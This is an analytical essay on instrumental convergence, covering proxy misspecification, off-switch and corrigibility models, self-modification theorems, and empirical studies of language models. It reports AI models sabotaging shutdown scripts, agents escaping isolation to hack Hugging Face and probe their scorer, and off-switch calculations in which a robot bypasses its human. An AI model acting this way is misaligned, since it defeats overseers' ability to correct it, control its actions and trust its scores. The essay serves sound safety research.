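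Evidence about real reward models is limited. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two reward models, and 16,000 answers from a language model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only small gains. This is evidence against assuming heavy-tailed errors by default, at least for those two models. But both were small by 2024 standards, and Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors probably aren't independent of quality and that future errors may have heavier tails.

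Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can know in advance where optimisation will begin to do harm, because nobody can write down the true goal. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the error's distribution has a heavy tail. People can often recognise a bad result without being able to write down the true goal, so designers may be able to stop when results get worse, unless the first bad result is irreversible.

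### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Loss can also arise without random errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but increasing it uses up limited resources. If the robot settles on a final state, it will have reduced every attribute missing from the proxy to its minimum, because this frees resources for the attributes the proxy includes.

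"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses a system that recommends content as an example. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and value the sum of their levels. No level can fall below 0, and the squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, for a total of 16. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, the system might first move to 5, 5, 5 and 5, for the best possible total, 20. But it can keep raising the proxy until the levels are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1.

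The loss in this version is small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that complete optimisation of any incomplete proxy will push true utility below any level you care to name if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, the result eventually becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
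- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. How far depends on the level of utility in question.

The first condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, increasing any attribute always takes at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources never rises and eventually shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The second condition fails in the version above because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, and zero isn't disastrous. It is more likely to hold for something like the climate, which could become bad enough to outweigh any gain in revenue.

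This model is closer to the concern about power than the results about tails are. Taking resources is useful to the robot whether or not its proxy is complete, but when the proxy leaves something out, the robot takes the resources from what was left out. The theorem also assumes that the robot gets as close as possible to the best attainable proxy score, and a limited agent may stop well before the damage begins.

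Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to prevent the loss. The robot could leave the missing attributes unchanged, which may be hard if nobody has listed them. Or people could regularly update the proxy to cover whatever they currently care about most. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, each update can guarantee some improvement until the most important attributes matter equally. This method works only if the robot doesn't interfere with the updates.

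### From a bad proxy to a loss of control

In the last step of their argument, Maier and colleagues claim that a system optimised hard for a faulty objective will resist correction. They argue that a system that acts on its own scores higher if it pursues the usual instrumental goals, so training will favour pursuing them. Controls that restrict the system rule out some high-scoring behaviour, so training will also favour resisting those controls. Designers can't fix this by adding a rule against such behaviour, because the rule would be misspecified too and the trained system might not satisfy it. They conclude that people will be unable to contain the system once it is capable enough.

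This step assumes instrumental convergence, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, so it isn't independent evidence for convergence. Goodhart's law doesn't imply convergence either. In one of their examples, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learnt to circle endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race. The agent optimised a bad proxy well without needing any power beyond control of its boat.

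The first step of these arguments also weakens their last, because if training can't be relied on to produce a system that satisfies its objective, it can't be relied on to produce one that finds every strategy the objective favours, including resistance. Training favours resistance only if resisting, or something closely related to it, raised the system's score. An imperfect rule against resistance might be enough if it makes resisting much worse than not resisting in the situations that matter.

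A better argument for linking bad objectives with danger depends on the agent's competence. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two kinds of ignorant robot. One has an untrained neural network controlling its joints, and will probably fall over and lie there harmlessly. The other is superintelligent, but uses an untrained network to decide which states of the world are good. It would do everything it could to reach the states its network happened to score highly, which would be disastrous because those states might look nothing like the present world. The random choosers in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem are more like the second robot, because they can bring about any outcome they pick.

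Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between the two robots' performance levels. They identify conditions under which almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They measure this information in bits, since an objective built from a k-bit message can't contain more than k bits of information about the designers' preferences. Under the same conditions, simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something useful.

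The result assumes that nearly all outcomes are about equally worthless and that the present state is much better than almost any of them. These assumptions seem reasonable for an agent that could rearrange the whole planet, but less so for one that can only edit a spreadsheet. Where they hold, a limited agent is safe only because it cannot reach the bad outcomes, so the same objective becomes dangerous if the agent's abilities grow.

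### An agent that knows its objective may be wrong

All of these agents treat their objective as given. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can take an action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Only the human knows what the action is worth to her.

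Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability .6 and −10 with probability .4. Acting at once has an expected value of .6 × 10 − .4 × 10 = 2. If the human always decides correctly, she will allow the action when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −10, so waiting has an expected value of .6 × 10 + .4 × 0 = 6. The robot should wait, even though it believes the action is probably good and waiting may get it switched off.

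Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. This follows from the same inequality that favours larger menus, because waiting keeps both acting and stopping available until the human, who knows their own values, can choose between them. Here, though, the robot keeps its options open by leaving the off switch alone.

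The robot still has a reason to avoid being switched off by accident. If waiting exposed it to lightning that would switch it off half the time, whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 1, so the robot should act at once. The robot accepts the human's decision only because it is evidence of what she wants.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, whatever the action is worth, waiting has an expected value of

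.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − .4 × q × 10 = 6 − 10q.

The expected value of waiting falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when q, the chance that the human errs, is greater than .4. The robot should then bypass her. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, acting at once beats waiting whenever p is greater than 1 − q, which means whenever the robot thinks its own judgement is more likely to be right than hers. A robot that is 60 per cent sure will defer to anyone who is right more than 60 per cent of the time, but if it learns enough to be 99 per cent sure, it will override someone who is right 98 per cent of the time.

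The robot has a reason to disable the off switch only if it expects the human to stop some good actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs about the action and any error rates. (One term in the main theorem is misprinted, but the last line of the proof is right.) If the human never stops a good action, waiting is at least as good as acting, however many bad actions she allows, because at worst she lets the robot do what it would have done anyway. In the example, if she always stops bad actions, the robot should bypass her once it expects her to stop more than two-thirds of the good ones.

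Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They model adults as making fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so deferring to them is more attractive for important decisions.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

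They also point out that, in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could instead disable the switch and then find out for certain whether the action was good, its expected payoff would be 6, compared with 5 for deferring to a human who errs one time in ten. The game also gives the robot no way to gather resources. A robot that doesn't know whether people want cherries or apples has a reason to keep both within reach, so doubt about its objective could make it both more willing to be switched off and more eager to acquire resources.

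### When the agent's doubts don't include the actual mistake

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain in the right way, because the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens if it isn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what it is.)

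In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus, and the robot then believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action whichever value θ has, so no recommendation from the human can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the program is faulty and θ is 1. These cases alone reduce the expected value of the game by 2.5, more than the rest can make up.

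Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain nothing by obeying it. The theorem about deferring requires the robot's beliefs about the human's reward to be correct given the evidence, and this robot's beliefs stay wrong however much evidence it receives. The example shows that this failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is, and the size of the loss depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the bad result were worth −10 instead of −50, the game would be worth playing on average, but the faulty robot would still ignore advice.

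Carey then tried several repairs. If the programmers make the robot obey shutdown orders automatically, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else, which gives an expected value of .9. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the switch, the faulty version will take it. A large reward for shutting down removes the reason to avoid the switch, but the robot then shuts itself down even when its program is correct, so the expected value is zero.

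A subtler repair is to give the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would expect to get by continuing, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid the switch. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, perhaps because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else. This is expected under the margin rule, because two options of equal value have no margin between them, so the smallest error or side benefit determines which one the agent takes.

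Carey concludes that an off switch should work even if the rest of the system contains errors. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers could check rigorously, and an agent that has a slight incentive to keep the module even if the agent's reward function is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts a later version of the off-switch game, by Garber and colleagues, in which the players can observe only part of the situation. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper specifies a small set of utilities and shows that they are enough to make an agent corrigible in the adapted game. It also defines a working switch as one that leaves the agent off if it waits and is then ordered to turn off. Programmers could still make a mistake in writing these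 utilities, as Carey's did with the minus sign, but a few short definitions should be easier to check than everything a person might want.

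## How capable an agent must be before convergent behaviour appears

An agent can have good reason to gain power but lack the ability to do so. How much ability it needs depends on the obstacles it faces. Deleting a shutdown script, for example, takes much less skill than running a factory. Turner and Tadepalli analysed this question for a video game, and since 2025 researchers have looked for convergent behaviour in language models.

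### Getting out of the first room

The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards in the game are so rare that learning algorithms failed at it for years. Turner and Tadepalli ask if changing the reward would affect whether a trained player leaves the first room.

Turner and Tadepalli begin with an ideal planner whose reward depends only on the screen after 1,000 steps, and which always reaches the screen with the highest reward. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, partly because the player can pick up more items. If there are at least n times as many screens outside as inside, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions lead the planner to leave as to stay. They prove this in an appendix. But a planner that found the best screen by checking every sequence of moves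 would have to check 5^1000 sequences, or about 10^699.

Real algorithms can learn only from the rooms they reach. For such algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward that adds up each item's fixed value for the items the player holds at the end, so designers can change the goal by changing these values.

| Algorithm | What it can explore | What a change in the reward can do | Support for the claim |
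|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | The first room | Nothing makes the player leave | DQN's known failure at this game |
| A hypothetical algorithm | Four rooms, one with a sword | Swapping the values of key and sword makes a player that stayed leave | A short argument from stated assumptions |
| Go-Explore | Probably the whole level | The player could aim for many different collections of items | An expectation, without a proof |

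The argument about four rooms assumes that every item has a different positive value and that the algorithm can get the sword. However, the paper's list of possible endings includes one where the player has both items. A player that could get both would leave regardless of the items' values, because both together are always worth more than the key alone, so the swap matters only for a player that has to choose between them.

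Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable because people want algorithms that work on many tasks. If a game gives a reward only for being at the starting point, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If the designers move that reward to the end of the game, an algorithm must learn to finish it, which most algorithms of 2022 could not do. An algorithm that could learn either task would be more useful and more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli call this speculation, and speculate further that sufficiently advanced training would give agents internal goals that vary with the reward, and that most of these goals would lead the agents to seek power.

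The first speculation is plausible for algorithms meant for general use, though a program can improve at a single task without becoming more flexible. The second needs more support, because an algorithm that responds well to changes in the reward can learn to leave the room, but it can also learn to stay if its designers reward staying. Greater ability removes an obstacle to convergent behaviour, but how often the behaviour appears still depends on the goals people train into the agent.

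The analysis also gives no general threshold of ability, since even DQN might be retargetable in a game with an easier exit.

### What a test has to rule out

Researchers test for convergent behaviour in a language model by putting it in a situation where one of the usual instrumental means is available and seeing whether the model takes it. They do this because nobody can permute the model's utilities over every outcome it might bring about. A model that takes the means may have worked out that it would help with its task, but there are other possible explanations.

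Language models first learn to predict text that people have written, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that resists shutdown may be continuing such a story. It may also be following an instruction, such as an order to finish a task whatever happens. Or its later training may have rewarded resistance directly, so that it repeats the behaviour without evaluating whether it is useful now.

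One way to tell instrumental reasoning from imitation or habit is to change whether the means is useful and keep everything else the same. If an agent avoids shutdown only when shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, that fits instrumental reasoning. An agent that was imitating a story or repeating a habit would be more likely to avoid shutdown whether or not it interfered with the task.

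### Whether more training produces more of it

If optimising an agent for an objective makes it pursue the usual instrumental goals, the signs should grow stronger during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on saved versions of an open language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers first trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

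Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 model versions the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues. The tasks invite a model to evade shutdown, copy itself, hack computers, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to share its developers' aims or deceive people in other ways. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed such reasoning.

| Stage of training | Tasks with convergent reasoning, out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
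|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After paired answers | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Reinforcement, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate of convergent reasoning rose early in training and then fell to less than half its initial level. The fall is probably not due to chance. Thirteen tasks produced convergent reasoning from the earliest version but not the final one, and three did the reverse. If each of these sixteen tasks had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

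The peak at step 200 is less certain. That step stands out partly because it had the highest rate of the fifteen later versions. In addition, a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at that step, close to the 50 per cent expected if both had guessed at random. The two judges agreed on 88 per cent of the answers for the final model.

Alparslan and colleagues found that the wording of the prompts accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. Their limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) per answer could also explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, so some of the later versions may have reached the limit before writing anything that a judge would count.

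Preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family as the 7-billion-parameter one also show a fall in convergent reasoning, from 35.5 per cent after training on example answers to 22.4 per cent at the end of training. Both figures are higher than the smaller model's at the same stage. Convergent reasoning therefore seems to increase with ability if ability is measured by size, but to decrease if it is measured by the amount of reinforcement learning. The two models differ by only eight tasks at each stage, though, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

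These results are evidence against the idea that more optimisation always brings more convergent reasoning. They are weaker evidence of how the model would act, because it only had to write an answer. Training on mathematics may also have taught it to stick to the question, without changing what it would do if it needed resources to solve a problem.

A model's answers may also depend heavily on what the prompt instructs it to value. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures this by adding a short ending to each prompt that either encourages the model to protect its ability to act or instructs it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The measure is the rate of convergent answers with the first ending minus the rate with the second. A larger gap means that a model's score on such a benchmark depends more on the prompt's instructions and is weaker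 evidence of what the model would do without those instructions.

### Agents that can act

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models that could run commands on a computer. The tasks were realistic and had low stakes, so that the models would be less likely to suspect a test or play the part of a rogue machine. In each task, a model could break an instruction to take a step that was more useful for certain goals. They varied how useful the forbidden step was, how clear the instruction was, whether anyone was monitoring the model and whether an honest route was open. They scored the results with programs that checked the state of the computer afterwards.

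In 1,680 samples, convergent behaviour was rare, though most of the models showed some. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases. If every model had the same number of samples, those two showed it about eight times as often, on average, as the other eight. Three tasks accounted for 84.9 per cent of the cases.

This is better evidence than written answers, because the models did something they had been told not to do. But models of similar ability behaved differently, which suggests that convergence doesn't follow from ability alone. How developers train a model also seems to matter a great deal, as does how easily the model can notice the forbidden step in a particular task.

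### Resisting shutdown

The best-known experiments on self-preservation come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that published the first of them in 2025. A model worked on a series of simple problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received notice that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems.

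*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. The rate of sabotage varied substantially between models and also depended on how strongly and clearly they were told to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

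Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that self-preservation explained the resistance to shutdown. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the task and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped. Palisade's researchers agreed that the models seemed to be trying to finish their task rather than to survive in general, but said that such wording had not ended all resistance in their own tests.

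The agreement matters more for instrumental convergence than the dispute does. Omohundro's chess robot stayed on only to pursue its goal, and a model that disables a script to finish its problems is doing much the same. Under the hypothesis, we would therefore expect the model to care about the task and not about survival.

The hypothesis is also consistent with a clearer instruction stopping the behaviour. If a model's goal is to do what the prompt asks, and the prompt puts shutdown first, resisting shutdown no longer serves that goal. But the result shows that, at least in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reason to stay on was weak enough for one sentence in the prompt to outweigh it.

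But the experiments don't show that models with many different goals would resist shutdown, because all the models had roughly the same goal of answering the problems. Training may also have taught them directly to get round whatever stops a program from running, because a model that does so solves more coding problems. Imitation seems less likely, given the reasoning that Rajamanoharan and Nanda read, though a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour. A useful test would be to repeat the experiment with a task that the model could complete only by letting the machine shut down. A model that reasons about means and ends should then allow the shutdown, but one that has only learned to remove obstacles might still disable the script.

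Convergence also isn't needed to explain most of the models' behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well be evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some systems resist in some situations, which the experiments support, from the claim that future systems will resist when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. These models were certainly able to disable a simple script, so ability alone didn't make resistance common in this case.

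### Whether agents stay consistent over long tasks

Gaining resources and using them later takes many steps, and an agent whose behaviour wanders along the way may never get the benefit. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They use the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance,

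and define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. Suppose a robot should stop at a mark on the floor. If it always stops 3 centimetres to the right, its bias² is 9 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it stops 3 centimetres to the left half the time and 3 centimetres to the right the other half, its average position is correct, but its variance is 9 and its error-incoherence is 1. Squared error is 9 in both cases.

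Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were less consistent on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the experimenters compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still less consistent.

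Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, errors became more consistent on easy questions as models grew but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned what to aim for faster than they learned to keep aiming for it over many steps.

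They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. If so, the agents best able to gain power might also be too erratic to seek it deliberately. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 5 to 0.4 and variance from 5 to 1.6, error-incoherence rises from .5 to .8 while total error falls by four-fifths.

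The measure also captures little about the means an agent uses. Two attempts at a task may end differently even if the agent acquires the same resources in both. The random chooser in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is an extreme example, because its final outcome varies as much as possible, yet it usually survives.

Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number without changing the bias. This works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't repeat an action in the world and take the average. Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting errors to help too. They chose tasks whose objectives they thought were well specified. Where the objective is wrong, they worry that bias will come to make up most of the error as models improve, because a better model will pursue the wrong objective more accurately.

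### The agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was running on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident, and their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

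Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The benchmark's developers say this is true of about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. These agents looked for a way to pass anyway. METR judged that the main motive for the attack was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers.

An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing more than one motive per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. It classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely and warns that the AI systems it used for analysis were often unreliable.

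The agents had worked out the expected answers, but thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, it did not, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. They did not know what their proxy objective rewarded, and they put a lot of effort into finding out.

Learning about the scorer looks like an instrumental step, and an agent that can't do its task properly has the most reason to take it. Suppose this step takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1 of a pass, and gives an agent that would otherwise fail a 0.3 chance of passing. An agent with an impossible task gains 0.2 on balance. An agent with a 0.9 chance of solving its task honestly would need the information only one time in ten, so its expected benefit is 0.03, which is less than the 0.1 it gives up in effort. In this example the less capable agent has more reason to seek information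 and access, as long as it is capable enough to get them.

The agents were unsure only about how the scorer would measure success. They had clear instructions about which methods were allowed, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot had reason to defer to the human because it didn't know what she wanted. Uncertainty about the scorer gives an agent reason to study the measurement, but no reason to ask people what they want. METR found a few agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

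METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something useful, so they don't seem to have planned it by working out its consequences. This fits a limited agent that treats access as generally worth having, but also one that has picked up the habit of looking for weaknesses.

Training could have produced such a habit. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models trained in four games, each with a built-in flaw, often learned to exploit the flaws for reward without being told to. METR did not investigate how the OpenAI agents had been trained, but one researcher mentioned that developers had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Some of the agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Of the 100 agents whose motives the AI system sorted, 25 joined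 at least partly because another agent had assigned them work.

A high score may also have been a final goal for the agents. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several possible goals of this kind, including reward on the current task, reinforcement of each individual action, and deployment. If the agents had such a goal, learning about the scorer was still a means to it. But the case would then show many agents with the same final goal choosing the same means, whereas instrumental convergence is about agents with different final goals. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model, and the agents were also talking to each other, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 700 independent agents would be.

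Not all the agents had a strong motive to preserve themselves. Some risked failing their own tasks, or agreed to end their runs early, to get information for the others. Bostrom had noted that the survival of one particular copy may matter little to a software agent, and some of the agents reasoned that their own chances of passing were already close to zero. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing by helping.

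METR thought that the group of agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. Some experiments required one agent to finish its run while others waited for the result. A group may therefore be capable of convergent behaviour before any of its members is, and tests that run one agent at a time would miss this.

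## Whether an imperfect agent preserves its own goals

Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to protect their goals as well as their existence, since a chess program that came to prefer draughts would win fewer chess games. But the argument assumes that the agent can tell which changes to itself would be harmful and refuses all of them, and a limited agent may accept some harmful changes.

### What a perfect agent does with the ability to change itself

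Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step, their agent acts in the world and picks the policy it will follow at the next step, with no penalty for changing it. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step and discounts later utilities by a factor γ per step.

What the agent does with this ability depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

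| Agent | Whose utility function it uses to judge the future | Which policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future self's | Either its present policy or the new one | It gives itself a goal that everything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its own present one | Its present policy, whatever it installs | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its own present one | The policy it installs | It makes only harmless changes |

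Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, since its future self would be perfectly satisfied. Afterwards it might fight to stop anyone from restoring the old goal, or it might not care what happened to it. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because it currently wants to win and its future self would stop trying to.

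Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs is also optimal by the original utility function in every situation the agent reaches. The agent therefore loses nothing by being able to modify itself. The proof is by contradiction. If a new policy would do worse after some possible observation, installing it would have a lower expected utility than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent wouldn't install it. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, or change what it would do in situations its actions never lead to.

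If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also modify itself to stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility.

### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but allowed the agent to be imperfect in four ways:

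- It chooses imperfectly. Its expected discounted utility is up to ε below the best it could get.
- It has a slightly wrong utility function, which misjudges the utility of each step by up to ε.
- It has slightly wrong beliefs. The probability it gives to any set of possible next observations is wrong by up to ε.
- It is too impatient, and uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ\*.

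Agents with only the last three faults always choose the best action by their own standards. Tětek and colleagues calculated the most that each kind of agent can lose at step t, which is the best expected utility available from then on minus what the agent will actually get. They do not discount this loss back to the start. The last column of the table assumes an error of .01 and a correct discount factor of .9, so the most an agent can get or lose is 1/(1 − .9) = 10.

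| Imperfection | Greatest expected loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | ε/γ^(t − 1), up to a limit of 1/(1 − γ) | .01 at step 1, 1.75 at step 50, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility | 2ε/(1 − γ) | .2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | (1/γ) × [2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))] | 1.83 at any step |
| Impatience | about (2γ\*^(−1/lg γ) − 1)/(1 − γ\*), where lg is the logarithm to base 2 | .69 at any step, if the agent uses .89 instead of .9 |

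Two of these formulas correct errors in the published ones. For wrong beliefs, the published formula omits a factor of 1/γ, which the last line of the proof drops by mistake, and gives about 1.65. The correct value for the paper's own example of a bad case is 1.69. For impatience, the paper's short formula omits the minus sign in the exponent and gives a loss of about 27, although the agent can lose at most 10. Neither error affects the paper's conclusions.

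The bound on the loss from a wrong utility function comes from applying the margin rule to a long plan. Suppose one action is worth 1 at each step and another is worth 0.98, but the agent thinks both are worth 0.99. The agent may take the worse action every time, losing 0.02 per step and 0.2 over the whole plan.

Wrong beliefs can do more damage because the errors compound. An agent that mispredicts the next observation will base its later predictions on that mistake. Its predictions can be off by about .10 after ten steps and .63 after a hundred, though discounting makes the later ones matter less.

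An agent that is too impatient does badly when the better option requires waiting. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 1 at each of the first six steps with nothing afterwards, and nothing for six steps with a reward of 1 at every step after that. With a discount factor of .89, it narrowly prefers the early rewards. Under the correct factor of .9, the early rewards are worth .63 less than the later ones.

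The loss from these three faults doesn't grow over time, and the ability to self-modify doesn't increase it. An agent that chooses perfectly never installs a policy it considers worse, so it keeps its utility function, including any mistake in it. Tětek and colleagues count the mistake as a loss only because they compare the agent with one that has the correct utility function.

### How a small error of choice grows

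An agent that chooses imperfectly can accept a huge loss if it is far enough away, because discounting makes the loss look small. Tětek and colleagues construct an example in which the agent can accept losses smaller than .01. It earns 1 at each step if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and it discounts rewards by a factor of .9 per step. At every step it installs a new policy. The first 66 policies work, and all the later ones do nothing. From step 67 on, the agent earns nothing, a loss worth 10 at that step. At step 1, the same loss is worth only 10 × .9^66, or slightly less than .01, so the agent's first choice was within .01 of the best possible one.

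The general bound follows from the same calculation. An expected loss of δ at step t equals γ^(t − 1) × δ when discounted to the first step. This can't be more than ε, so δ can't be more than ε/γ^(t − 1).

Making the agent more accurate doesn't help much. Reducing the error tenfold, from .01 to .001, only delays the bound's maximum from step 67 to step 89. Making the agent more patient helps more. With an error of .01 and a discount factor of .99, the bound doesn't reach its maximum until step 918, although the most the agent can lose rises to 100.

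It may not be obvious what self-modification has to do with this, since a program that never changed could also contain a timer that stopped it working after 66 steps. Tětek and colleagues have in mind a fixed agent that stays within .01 of the best choice in every situation it meets. As the loss gets closer, it starts to count for more than .01, and such an agent then avoids it. An agent that can modify itself may by then have replaced itself with a successor that has no such standard. (Their theorem comparing the two requires the fixed agent to be within .01 only at the start, which wouldn't rule out the timer.)

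A loss can also look small because it is unlikely. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a certain signal at the first step. It could install a policy that becomes useless from the second step onwards if the signal appears. This would lose it 9, but the expected loss is only .009. The bound therefore applies to the average over everything the agent might observe, and in a rare case an agent can lose nearly everything almost at once. (Tětek and colleagues give this example too, but with the common and rare signals swapped by mistake.)

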